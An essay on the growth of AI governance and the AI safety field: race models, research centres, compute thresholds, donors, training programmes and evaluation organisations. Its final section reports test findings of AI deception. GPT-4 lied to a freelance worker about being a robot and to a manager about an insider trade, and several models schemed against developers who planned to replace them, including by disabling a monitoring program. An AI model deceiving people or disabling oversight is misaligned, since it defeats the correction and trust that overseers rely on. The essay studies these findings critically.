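AI governance is research and policy work on the institutions, laws and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Much of it grew out of the worry that even if somebody works out how to align an advanced AI, the people who build the first one may be in too much of a hurry to use the method. Technology lawyers were already writing about privacy and faulty software in 2013, but an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The paper cites seven works, including Good's 1965 paper, Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. All seven are about very intelligent machines or dangerous information, and none is about law or arms control.

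### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a matter of luck. It can be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

*c* − *s*

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 1.4 that takes every precaution scores 0.4. A rival with capability 1 and safety 0.5 scores 0.5, so the rival wins and there is an even chance of disaster.

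A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do.

In one example, two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, know neither their own capability nor each other's. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries a 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The team gains nothing from the cut, so both teams take every precaution.

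If each team now learns its own capability, a weak team risks little by cutting precautions, because it will probably lose the race anyway. With these numbers, a team sets its safety level at half its capability, so one with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3. The more capable team still wins, but it may be fairly weak too, and the chance of disaster rises to a third.

If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3. If it sets its safety any higher than 0.3, a rival that drops every precaution will overtake it. The chance of disaster is now 5/12, or about 42%. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these results for μ = 2:

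| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only their own when capability matters little and the teams are not very hostile to each other.

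The result depends on strong assumptions. The first AI has to be so powerful that coming second is worth little, all teams have to be equally hostile, and no government can step in. Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where teams don't know their own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That case fits 2026 poorly, because companies now compare their models on public tests within days of a release. The assumption that precautions always slow a team down is also doubtful. InstructGPT, for example, came out of alignment research and was a better product than GPT-3.

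Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rival projects build trust, share technology or merge. They also saw a case for secrecy in some situations, but admitted that it makes trust harder to build. A treaty would face the same conflict between secrecy and trust, because a state that inspects its rival's projects to check compliance also learns how far ahead or behind those projects are.

### Dafoe's agenda and two research centres

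Concern about AI and security soon spread beyond people interested in superintelligence. Brundage and Avin's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had 26 authors, including some from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank. They looked only about five years ahead, at dangers such as automated phishing, drone attacks and faked videos, which readers could take seriously without any view on human extinction.

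In 2017 Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, told an effective altruism conference in Boston that superhuman AI could transform international politics within decades, and he called for research on "AI grand strategy". His *AI Governance* (2018) sets out a research agenda for people who put extreme stakes first, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". In it he thanked Bostrom, Karnofsky, Amodei and Yudkowsky, among many others.

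Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that expects a big push of 6 to 24 months to produce a system with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and military strategy. AI safety concerns how the laboratory should build the system, while AI governance concerns whether the people in charge have the incentives, time and institutions to build it well, and what other companies and states will do in the meantime.

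Dafoe described four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. A government could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship permanent. A great power could start a war because it feared that a rival's AI was about to give it a decisive advantage. Somebody could build a superhuman system with the wrong goals, which Dafoe, citing the 2013 model, thought much more likely in a race. Or competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value to gain the power they need to survive.

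Dafoe included familiar subjects such as inequality and surveillance, but his reasons for studying them were unusual. He thought autonomous weapons mattered partly because a dictator who had them would no longer need the consent of army officers, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. Surveillance mattered to him because it could entrench a tyranny but could also let states verify an AI treaty, whereas a privacy lawyer would more likely start with the rights of the person being watched. He wondered whether cryptography could make such verification possible without exposing private data.

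Dafoe's group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, within the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and the centre's place at the university depended on his position there, so GovAI became an independent nonprofit. It had already considered forming a nonprofit to support what it called the "longtermist AI governance community", partly because a nonprofit would involve less administration.

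A commenter on the announcement asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of companies like Google, which owns DeepMind. GovAI's representative answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that the centre's work had seldom taken a side on whether there should be more regulation. Staying out of a decision is a good safeguard when the centre is ranking companies, for example, but it does less to protect the choice of what to study.

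The second centre, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), began with far more money. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET in 2019, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, once head of the Singularity Institute, evaluated the grant. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, and several of his colleagues came from the CIA, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy and later sat on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman.

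Open Philanthropy's reasoning was close to the argument of the race model. It thought that security officials often confused a technological lead with safety, although a lead does nothing to prevent accidents and pursuing one might cause them. It also feared that CSET might prompt premature regulation just by drawing attention to AI. Open Philanthropy later gave CSET another $42 million. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Its other funders included the Hewlett Foundation, which has no particular tie to effective altruism.

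### Thresholds, licences and safety frameworks

In 2012 Muehlhauser argued that governments could not police AI research because it seemed to need only a few computers. By the early 2020s the most capable models needed thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies could make. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, explains in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that computing power appeals to regulators because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it more easily than they can with data or algorithms.

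A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training used more than a set number of calculations. A common approximation is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses a "systemic risk", so its developer would have extra duties. President Biden's order of October 2023 set the line for reporting to the American government at 10²⁶, and the same developer would have had nothing to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the figure again in a law that year.

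Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists studies of two complications. Other developers can modify a finished model, often with little computing power. Models also increasingly gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a threshold on training compute doesn't measure. A threshold probably works best as an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely.

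Licensing would go further by letting a government stop anyone from building or releasing a model without adequate precautions. In the race model, this would set a minimum for *s*, so no team could win by going below it. Researchers from GovAI and several AI companies raised the idea in a paper in 2023, and senators on the Judiciary Committee proposed a version of it that September. Critics replied that licences would protect the large companies best able to obtain them. Congress has not passed such a law.

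Company safety frameworks have spread much further. In these documents, a company names abilities that would make a model too dangerous without stronger safeguards and says how it will keep the risk acceptable. GovAI gives companies feedback on their drafts and has studied how outsiders could check whether companies comply. It has also criticised provisions that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model. In the 2013 race model, the leader cuts its precautions for much the same reason when it sees a rival close behind.

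### Posts in Washington, London and Brussels

Much of the field's influence has come from people it trained who then took government jobs. In Brussels, GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice for the most capable models as a vice-chair, and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the code's safety chapter. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. In London, Jade Leung, who had helped run GovAI at Oxford, became chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

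The main route in Washington was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people in technology policy. It places them for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Open Philanthropy was its first funder, with $2.9 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

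In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) relayed that the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI law with Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, one of the senators behind the licensing plan, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such posts. Critics mainly complained that the network drew Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

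The same month, in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. Matsakis thought that the groups belonged to one ideological tradition, whatever their disagreements, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it.

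Supporters of the fellowships argue that government badly needs people who understand the technology. Open Philanthropy had made a similar argument for CSET in 2019, saying that the effects of AI would depend heavily on whether officials had good advice. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that Horizon had placed every fellow and that everyone who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. These figures show that the programme fills jobs, but not whether the fellows' advice was balanced, which critics had questioned.

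Nobody seems to dispute who paid, but it is much less clear what effect the money had. The licensing plan could have come from the fellow in Blumenthal's office, but Sam Altman had publicly asked the Senate for licensing that May, and the plan failed anyway. Lazzaro also points out that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, so the fellows were not the only people trying to influence Congress.

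By 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was attacking the same network. He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025). The critics of 2023 had instead accused the network of helping technology companies escape regulation. Both based their accusations on the same donors, which suggests that funding records alone are weak evidence of whose interests the work serves.

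### Whether the field is still longtermist

The organisations now describe themselves differently. LawAI began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, which was conceived in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. It said that "the longtermism paradigm" influenced its approach, and it co-organised a conference on law and longtermism. LawAI now gives its purpose as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI". Winter still writes that today's legal decisions may shape humanity's path, but "for decades to come", a much shorter period than Bostrom considers.

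New names may be partly tactical. Matsakis mentions the head of one new think tank, who had been an active organiser in effective altruism and tried to distance himself from the movement after the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of its largest donors. The Next Web reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defended the movement's goals but said its name "definitely has a lot of baggage".

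Research agendas are better evidence than names, and GovAI's has changed a good deal since 2018. In 2025 its researchers studied how AI affects jobs and legal work. They also studied whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, and their provisional figures indicate that they are not. These questions would interest economists with no knowledge of longtermism.

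GovAI also still studies catastrophes, but it often measures the harm without counting future lives. Luca Righetti estimated that if AI helped many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Like Bostrom, Righetti calculates expected value, but the victims he counts are people alive at the time of the attack, so one can accept his conclusion without giving any weight to 10¹⁶ future lives.

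Some researchers still openly take a longtermist view. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) proposes work on how to govern space, when people might make deals with AI systems, and whether to leave some decisions to later generations. It also plans to help companies guard against a small group using AI to seize power, a more immediate version of Dafoe's first catastrophe. Forethought expected to spend $4.1 million to $5.1 million in 2026, and GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025.

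Newer entrants often come from outside longtermist circles. The *Autumn Newsletter* of Oxford's newer AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) lists, among others, a former adviser to the American climate envoy John Kerry and a doctoral student in socio-legal studies who researches how people form their judgments of AI risks. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) argued in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that concerns that began in effective altruism and similar circles had spread to lawyers, biologists and officials in several countries. But Frazier counts anyone with detailed and serious fears about AI, including fears about existing social problems, so his community is bound to look diverse.

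The change may also be smaller than the job titles suggest. GovAI received 18,000 applications for fewer than a hundred fellowship places in 2025, so its staff strongly influence who enters the field. A year after their fellowships, about 60% of its fellows are in longer-term AI governance jobs.

GovAI's sources of funding have changed least. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money) and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The institutional donors it thanked in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which also grew out of effective altruism. GovAI still depends on donors who came to AI through longtermist beliefs, although most of its work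 no longer requires those beliefs.

The OpenAI Foundation is the most likely large alternative to Coefficient Giving, but it controls one of the companies that governance researchers most need to study. Berger told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the two funders now overlap considerably in the causes they choose, including preparing society for AI's effects. After leaving Oxford, GovAI said that it did not accept money from private companies, and a commenter urged it to make this a permanent rule.

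## Money, training programmes and growth, 2021 to 2026

Stephen McAleese estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. In 2012, someone worried about AI could do little more than write on LessWrong and hope that a small nonprofit would notice. By 2026, that person could take a course, win a paid fellowship, get a desk in a shared office and then a salaried job, and one donor might have helped pay for every step.

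### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 there seemed to be plenty of money. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, opened its Future Fund that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

The fund's staff wanted to find out how fast a small team could give money away. They gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually took no more than 72 hours to approve the grants these people suggested. They also accepted applications from anyone for three weeks, and funded 69 of the more than 1,700 they received. By mid-June, AI accounted for 76 of the fund's 262 grants and investments but only $20 million of the $132 million. Effective altruism projects had received $34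 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes $30 million.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's team resigned the same day. Some university researchers never got money that the fund had promised them, while others tried to pay grants back before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) describes how FTX's new managers, who wanted to trace its donations, requested records of at least $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The managers had two years to bring claims, so most recipients they had not sued by November 2024 were probably safe from being sued.

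The collapse also hurt people who had never received a grant. Some had left other jobs to work on AI safety because funding looked secure, and they now had to compete for roughly the amount of money that had existed before FTX. Nobody knows how many there were, though one guess is in the hundreds. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and that its managers sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to help repay customers.

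### From a course to a job

The training programmes survived because they had other donors. A typical newcomer to the field starts with a student group, such as those at Stanford and Harvard, or an introductory course from BlueDot Impact. The next step is often a fellowship, with a few months spent on a research project under an experienced mentor.

The best-known fellowship is MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022 to 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The number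 of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to almost one, so the field now has many more people able to supervise beginners. In autumn 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year.

Getting in is hard. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120 of them, or roughly 5%, received offers, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* (2026). A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. For experimental research, MATS then ranked the rest by a score:

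0.50 × *m* × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The multiplier *m* depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the projects they applied for. It is 1 for a direct match, 0.85 for a related background and 0.6 for a distant one. If two applicants would each get 80 points for every skill, the one with directly relevant experience scores 80 and the one from a distant field scores 64. This is a reasonable way to find people who can start quickly, but it makes it harder for people with unfamiliar training to get in.

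Fellows in the next MATS cohort will receive $19,200, another $24,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Coefficient Giving put the figure at over 80% in its March 2026 letter, though the two may count different groups or jobs. MATS selects very capable people who already want this kind of work, and many would probably have found it anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better measure of what the programme adds. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, in its advertising as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

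After a fellowship, many people work from shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley or the London Initiative for Safe AI, where they meet possible employers and donors. Jobs have not kept up with the number of people who want them. In 2025, one of MATS's leaders estimated that fellowship applications were growing 80% a year, but the number of working researchers only 25%. At those rates, applications would grow almost sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would only about double.

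### Counting the workers

McAleese used web searches and Google's Gemini to find AI safety organisations, then looked at their websites and estimated how many full-time workers each had. Someone who spends half their time on AI safety counts as half a worker. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance or advocacy.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
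|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 620 | 27% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 489 | 70% |
| Total | 400 | 1,109 | 40% |

The growth rates in the table compare the two counts. McAleese instead fitted curves to the founding dates and sizes of organisations on the 2025 list, going back to 2010. For technical work, the best fit was exponential growth of 24% a year in the number of organisations and 21% in the number of workers. An earlier version of this model had predicted 484 technical workers for 2025, but McAleese found 620. For non-technical work, a straight line fitted well, although growth seemed to speed up around 2023.

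A fivefold rise in three years is hard to reconcile with linear growth. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 195 of the 489 non-technical workers on the list. The other 294 work at organisations that mostly existed when McAleese counted only 100. Some of those organisations have certainly grown, but the second count probably also used broader criteria for inclusion, which would explain part of the rise.

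People often class two of the older organisations, the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, as AI ethics groups. McAleese counts 15 workers at each. Together they make up only 6% of the non-technical total, so leaving them out would barely change the growth figures. McAleese also counts 25 workers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The European AI Office, with 50 workers, and the British and American government institutes, with 35 between them, do represent new jobs. Whether those officials belong to the AI safety camp depends on how one defines membership.

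Other commenters thought the total was too low. A researcher at Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre said that McAleese had counted people at AI safety *organisations*, and so missed academics who do the same work under another name. McAleese listed 10 workers at the centre, while the researcher put the figure at 18. The list also left out many Chinese groups. Another commenter pointed out that the technical curves seemed to flatten in 2025, and McAleese said this was because the year wasn't over. Some errors raise the total instead. Apart Research, which runs short research events, appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 workers and once with 40.

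The oldest lineage is also now a small part of the field, judging by the list. Its four agent foundations groups have 18 of the 645 workers on the full technical list, just under 3%. Ten of those 18 work at MIRI, whose technical work McAleese marks as closed in 2024. Without MIRI, the share is 8 out of 620, or 1.3%. Goodfire, a company founded in 2024 to study the inside of neural networks, has 29 workers.

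There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21% would bring the technical total to about 750, which may well be too low because donors have committed much more money since. Even if safety research were growing fast, it might not be catching up with the rest of AI. One commenter estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year.

### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

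Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation says it expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. In the March letter, the chief executive had hoped that AI giving would increase dramatically in 2026 but warned that it might not.

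Coefficient Giving is in a hurry because its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years, so later grants might come too late. They also expect other donors to bring a great deal of money, and want organisations to be ready to spend it well. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years.

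Coefficient Giving's staff have also reduced their review of grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. A $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation. This approach resembles the Future Fund's, but Coefficient Giving has more than a decade of experience and its money does not come from customers' deposits.

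Depending on one donor carries risks even if the donor is careful. In early 2025 more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. When Good Ventures decided to stop supporting groups tied to the rationalist community, including LessWrong and MIRI, those groups had few other funders to approach. Very few people make the funding decisions. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three investigators for technical safety grants, who handled more than $140 million that year.

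### The dependence on Anthropic's shares

Most of the expected new donors work for AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that the company has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

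Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the co-founders' pledges in March 2026 from an estimate that each owned about 1.8% of the company:

7 × 1.8% × 80% ≈ 10% of Anthropic

At the company's valuation then of $380 billion, this came to about $38 billion. At $1 trillion it would be about $100 billion, less dilution from newer share issues. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, so the pledges may have lost tens of billions of dollars in value in nine days. Much of the money may go to work on malaria, animal welfare or other causes.

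Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' share prices, because the people who check them would lose their funding if the companies failed. In October 2026 Austin Chen, who co-founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, asked others in the field how likely it was that the leading companies would lose around 80% of their value within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), one respondent said that Claude put the probability at 10% and that they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the older donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth in AI.

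Some critics go further and say that the money corrupts the testing of AI models. Bass (2026), in a post on X that called for a congressional investigation, claimed that METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". According to Bass, Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of METR's wider network, so METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic. Longterm Wiki says that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, which is consistent with part of Bass's account, but nobody has confirmed the $7.7 billion figure.

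METR's financial link to Anthropic is too indirect to call "payroll". A harsh METR report would reduce METR's own funding only if it lowered Anthropic's share price and that shrank a foundation's budget, and METR's share of the loss would then be tiny. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned donations down to stay impartial. As stated, the rule would still allow it to accept a grant from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company.

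The evidence better supports a milder charge, that donors, grantees and company staff are too close to judge one another. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, disclosed in the March letter that his wife works at MATS. Anthropic's safety framework calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

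Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* concedes that SaferAI has nevertheless downgraded Anthropic, but concludes that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output". This seems right, because readers cannot tell from a few critical ratings what a rater with different funding would have said. For the same reason, other fields require people to disclose such ties whatever their conclusions.

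Bias could also affect what donors choose to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". There could be other reasons. American law forbids private foundations like Good Ventures from paying for election campaigns and restricts their support for lobbying, and Coefficient Giving's staff may think a pause is a bad idea. Elmore's suspicion will look stronger if Anthropic's employees give billions to evaluators and alignment researchers over the next few years and almost nothing to groups that want to stop the company. But people who chose to work there would probably give that way even without a financial motive.

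Coefficient Giving has admitted that too much of the field's money comes through it, and has asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Epoch AI openly accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published rules on donations from those companies' employees. Transformer, which reported this, discloses that it is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving.

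The money has not secured general loyalty to Anthropic. Several prominent safety researchers turned against the company before it listed, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that it is trying to get companies to compete on safety. Adler's remark is good evidence against a single disciplined network, but weaker evidence about organisations that rely on the money, because people who don't need it can speak more freely.

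### Outside the universities

The same donors made it possible for researchers to train and publish without a university, and critics say this has made the field insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why researchers left universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university can afford. Even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Hobbhahn compares three months in AI to three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning has also become unreliable, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Much of the field therefore relies on preprints, including researchers who are not concerned about extinction.

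AI safety researchers have gone further than most by also publishing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, an author must earn the trust of existing members; working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In 2023 David Krueger listed reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding ordinary machine learning venues. One was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others were not knowing how to write papers for those venues and being too busy.

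Hiring can work the same way. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for the agent foundations group Dovetail, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This saves time, but a group that recruits its friends is likely to share their mistakes.

This appears to have affected the research. Many newcomers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers in language processing complain that these newcomers ignore existing work and keep reinventing its methods. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

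Another group of researchers worries about studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users. They compare this work with studies from fifty years ago that claimed to have taught apes language, where scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and most of these authors expect very powerful AI soon. The critics take the danger seriously and want stricter experiments.

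Hendrycks and Krueger are both prominent members of the camp, so its members evidently do criticise one another. Insiders are less likely to notice assumptions they all share, such as about how soon powerful AI will arrive. MATS reports more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. Plenty of people therefore read its fellows' work, but these figures don't show how many of those readers come from outside the field.

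Universities have also become more welcoming to AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, says academics used to view the field with the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion, but that it is now a "super, super hot topic" among students. Being too busy is also a weaker excuse for not seeking outside criticism, since a donor that can approve $10 million in 12 days could easily pay statisticians, psychologists and sceptical computer scientists to check the most important results.

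## Evaluation organisations and government institutes, 2022 to 2026

An evaluation organisation tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually from outside the company that built them. In 2022 hardly anyone did this full-time. Company safety frameworks later created demand for this work, because a company that promises stronger safeguards once a model can help make a bioweapon needs someone to test whether the model can.

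### From the Alignment Research Center to METR and Apollo

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started an evaluation team in 2022 at Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and avoid being switched off. Omohundro had worried about similar behaviour in 2008. The team found that GPT-4 could not do these things. In a small part of the test that became famous, GPT-4, with a researcher's help, asked a freelance worker to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight.

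Testing appealed to people who otherwise agreed on little, because both those who expect a catastrophe and those who doubt it can specify in advance what a dangerous model would be able to do, then test for it. Barnes's team left the Alignment Research Center in 2023 and renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that December. It focuses on what models can do without human help, especially in AI research, because a model that greatly sped up the development of its successors would leave people less time to notice problems. METR also studies how reliably automated monitors catch misbehaving models.

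Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research in London in 2023 to find out whether models deceive the people they work for. In an early demonstration, GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulated company that badly needed profits. It traded on an illegal insider tip and then lied to its manager about the reason. In 2024 Apollo gave six models a goal and had them read files for their work which revealed that their developers meant to replace them or wanted something different. Five of the six schemed in at least one of the tests, for instance by disabling a monitoring program. The tests are good evidence that the models were able to scheme, but weaker evidence of how often they would in ordinary use, because Apollo had built situations in which scheming was the obvious way to reach the goal.

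Later organisations specialise in particular dangers. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics, tests AI models' knowledge of biology. On a set of practical laboratory problems that it helped write, expert virologists averaged 22% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Irregular, a security company, tests models' ability to hack. Many of the people who do this work learned their skills in biology or computer security, and the tests would be useful even to a government that wasn't concerned about superintelligence.

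### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's score on an ordinary test is a poor guide to what it could do at work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead proposed, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measuring ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR begins by timing the people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, who have about five years' experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as

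∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2 hours

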